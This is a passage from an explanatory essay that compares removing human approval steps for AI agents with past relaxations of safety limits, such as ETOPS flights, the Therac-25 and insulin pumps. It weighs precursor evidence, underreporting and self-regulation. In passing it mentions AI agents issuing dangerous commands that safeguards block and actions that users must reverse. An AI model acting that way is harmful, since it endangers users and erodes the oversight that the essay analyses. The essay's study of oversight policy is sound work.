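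It also helps if investigators can count small failures that come before large ones. Engines shut down far more often than planes crash, so the FAA could estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one. The Therac-20's blown fuses could have given a similar warning, but nobody connected them to a software fault until patients had died. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents may be dangerous commands that a safeguard blocks or actions that users have to reverse. A developer could publish how often these occur before it removed an approval step.

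The people at risk differed in how much choice they had. A person who uses an insulin pump takes the risk and gets the benefit, but a pedestrian has no say in whether a passing driver uses Autopilot. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that loosening a check was wise.

Restoring a limit may be harder than removing it, even when the technical change is simple. If airlines stopped hiring second pilots and manufacturers designed cockpits for one pilot, a regulator that wanted to require two again would have to wait years for both to adapt. An AI developer can restore an approval step to its software in a day, but its customers may already have dismissed the people who knew how to review the work.

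### Two weaknesses of the comparison

People record disasters much more carefully than harmless changes. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents from lawsuits, letters and government memos, and no such files would exist if the software had worked. The longer limits for twin-engine flights changed a whole industry, yet DeSantis found that few books or articles on aviation gave them more than a page or two. Many other companies may have removed a safeguard without harming anyone or having the change documented. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often relaxing a safety limit ends badly.

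Harm can also go unrecorded. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that medical devices caused in hospitals. American hospitals had no duty to report these events until the law changed in 1990. Few reports of harm after a change may mean that the change was safe or that nobody was collecting reports.

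The second weakness is that AI developers mostly set their own limits, whereas regulators in aviation and medicine can refuse permission. Oversight laws cover only some uses of AI. A developer that wants to drop an approval step from a coding agent usually doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company, which puts it closer to AECL or Tesla than to Boeing. The good results in aviation and insulin delivery came when limits were relaxed under outside control, so they are weak evidence that a company would do as well alone.

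AI systems also change faster and do more varied work. The FAA approved a particular plane with a particular engine, so a new engine needed new evidence. Fifty twin-engine planes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would log 250,000 engine-hours in a year. A popular AI agent could work that many hours much sooner, but its developer might replace the model a few months later, and some of the evidence would no longer apply. Engineers also agree on what counts as an engine shutdown, while developers have no comparable standard for when an agent has failed, so two companies could report the same failure rate and mean different things.
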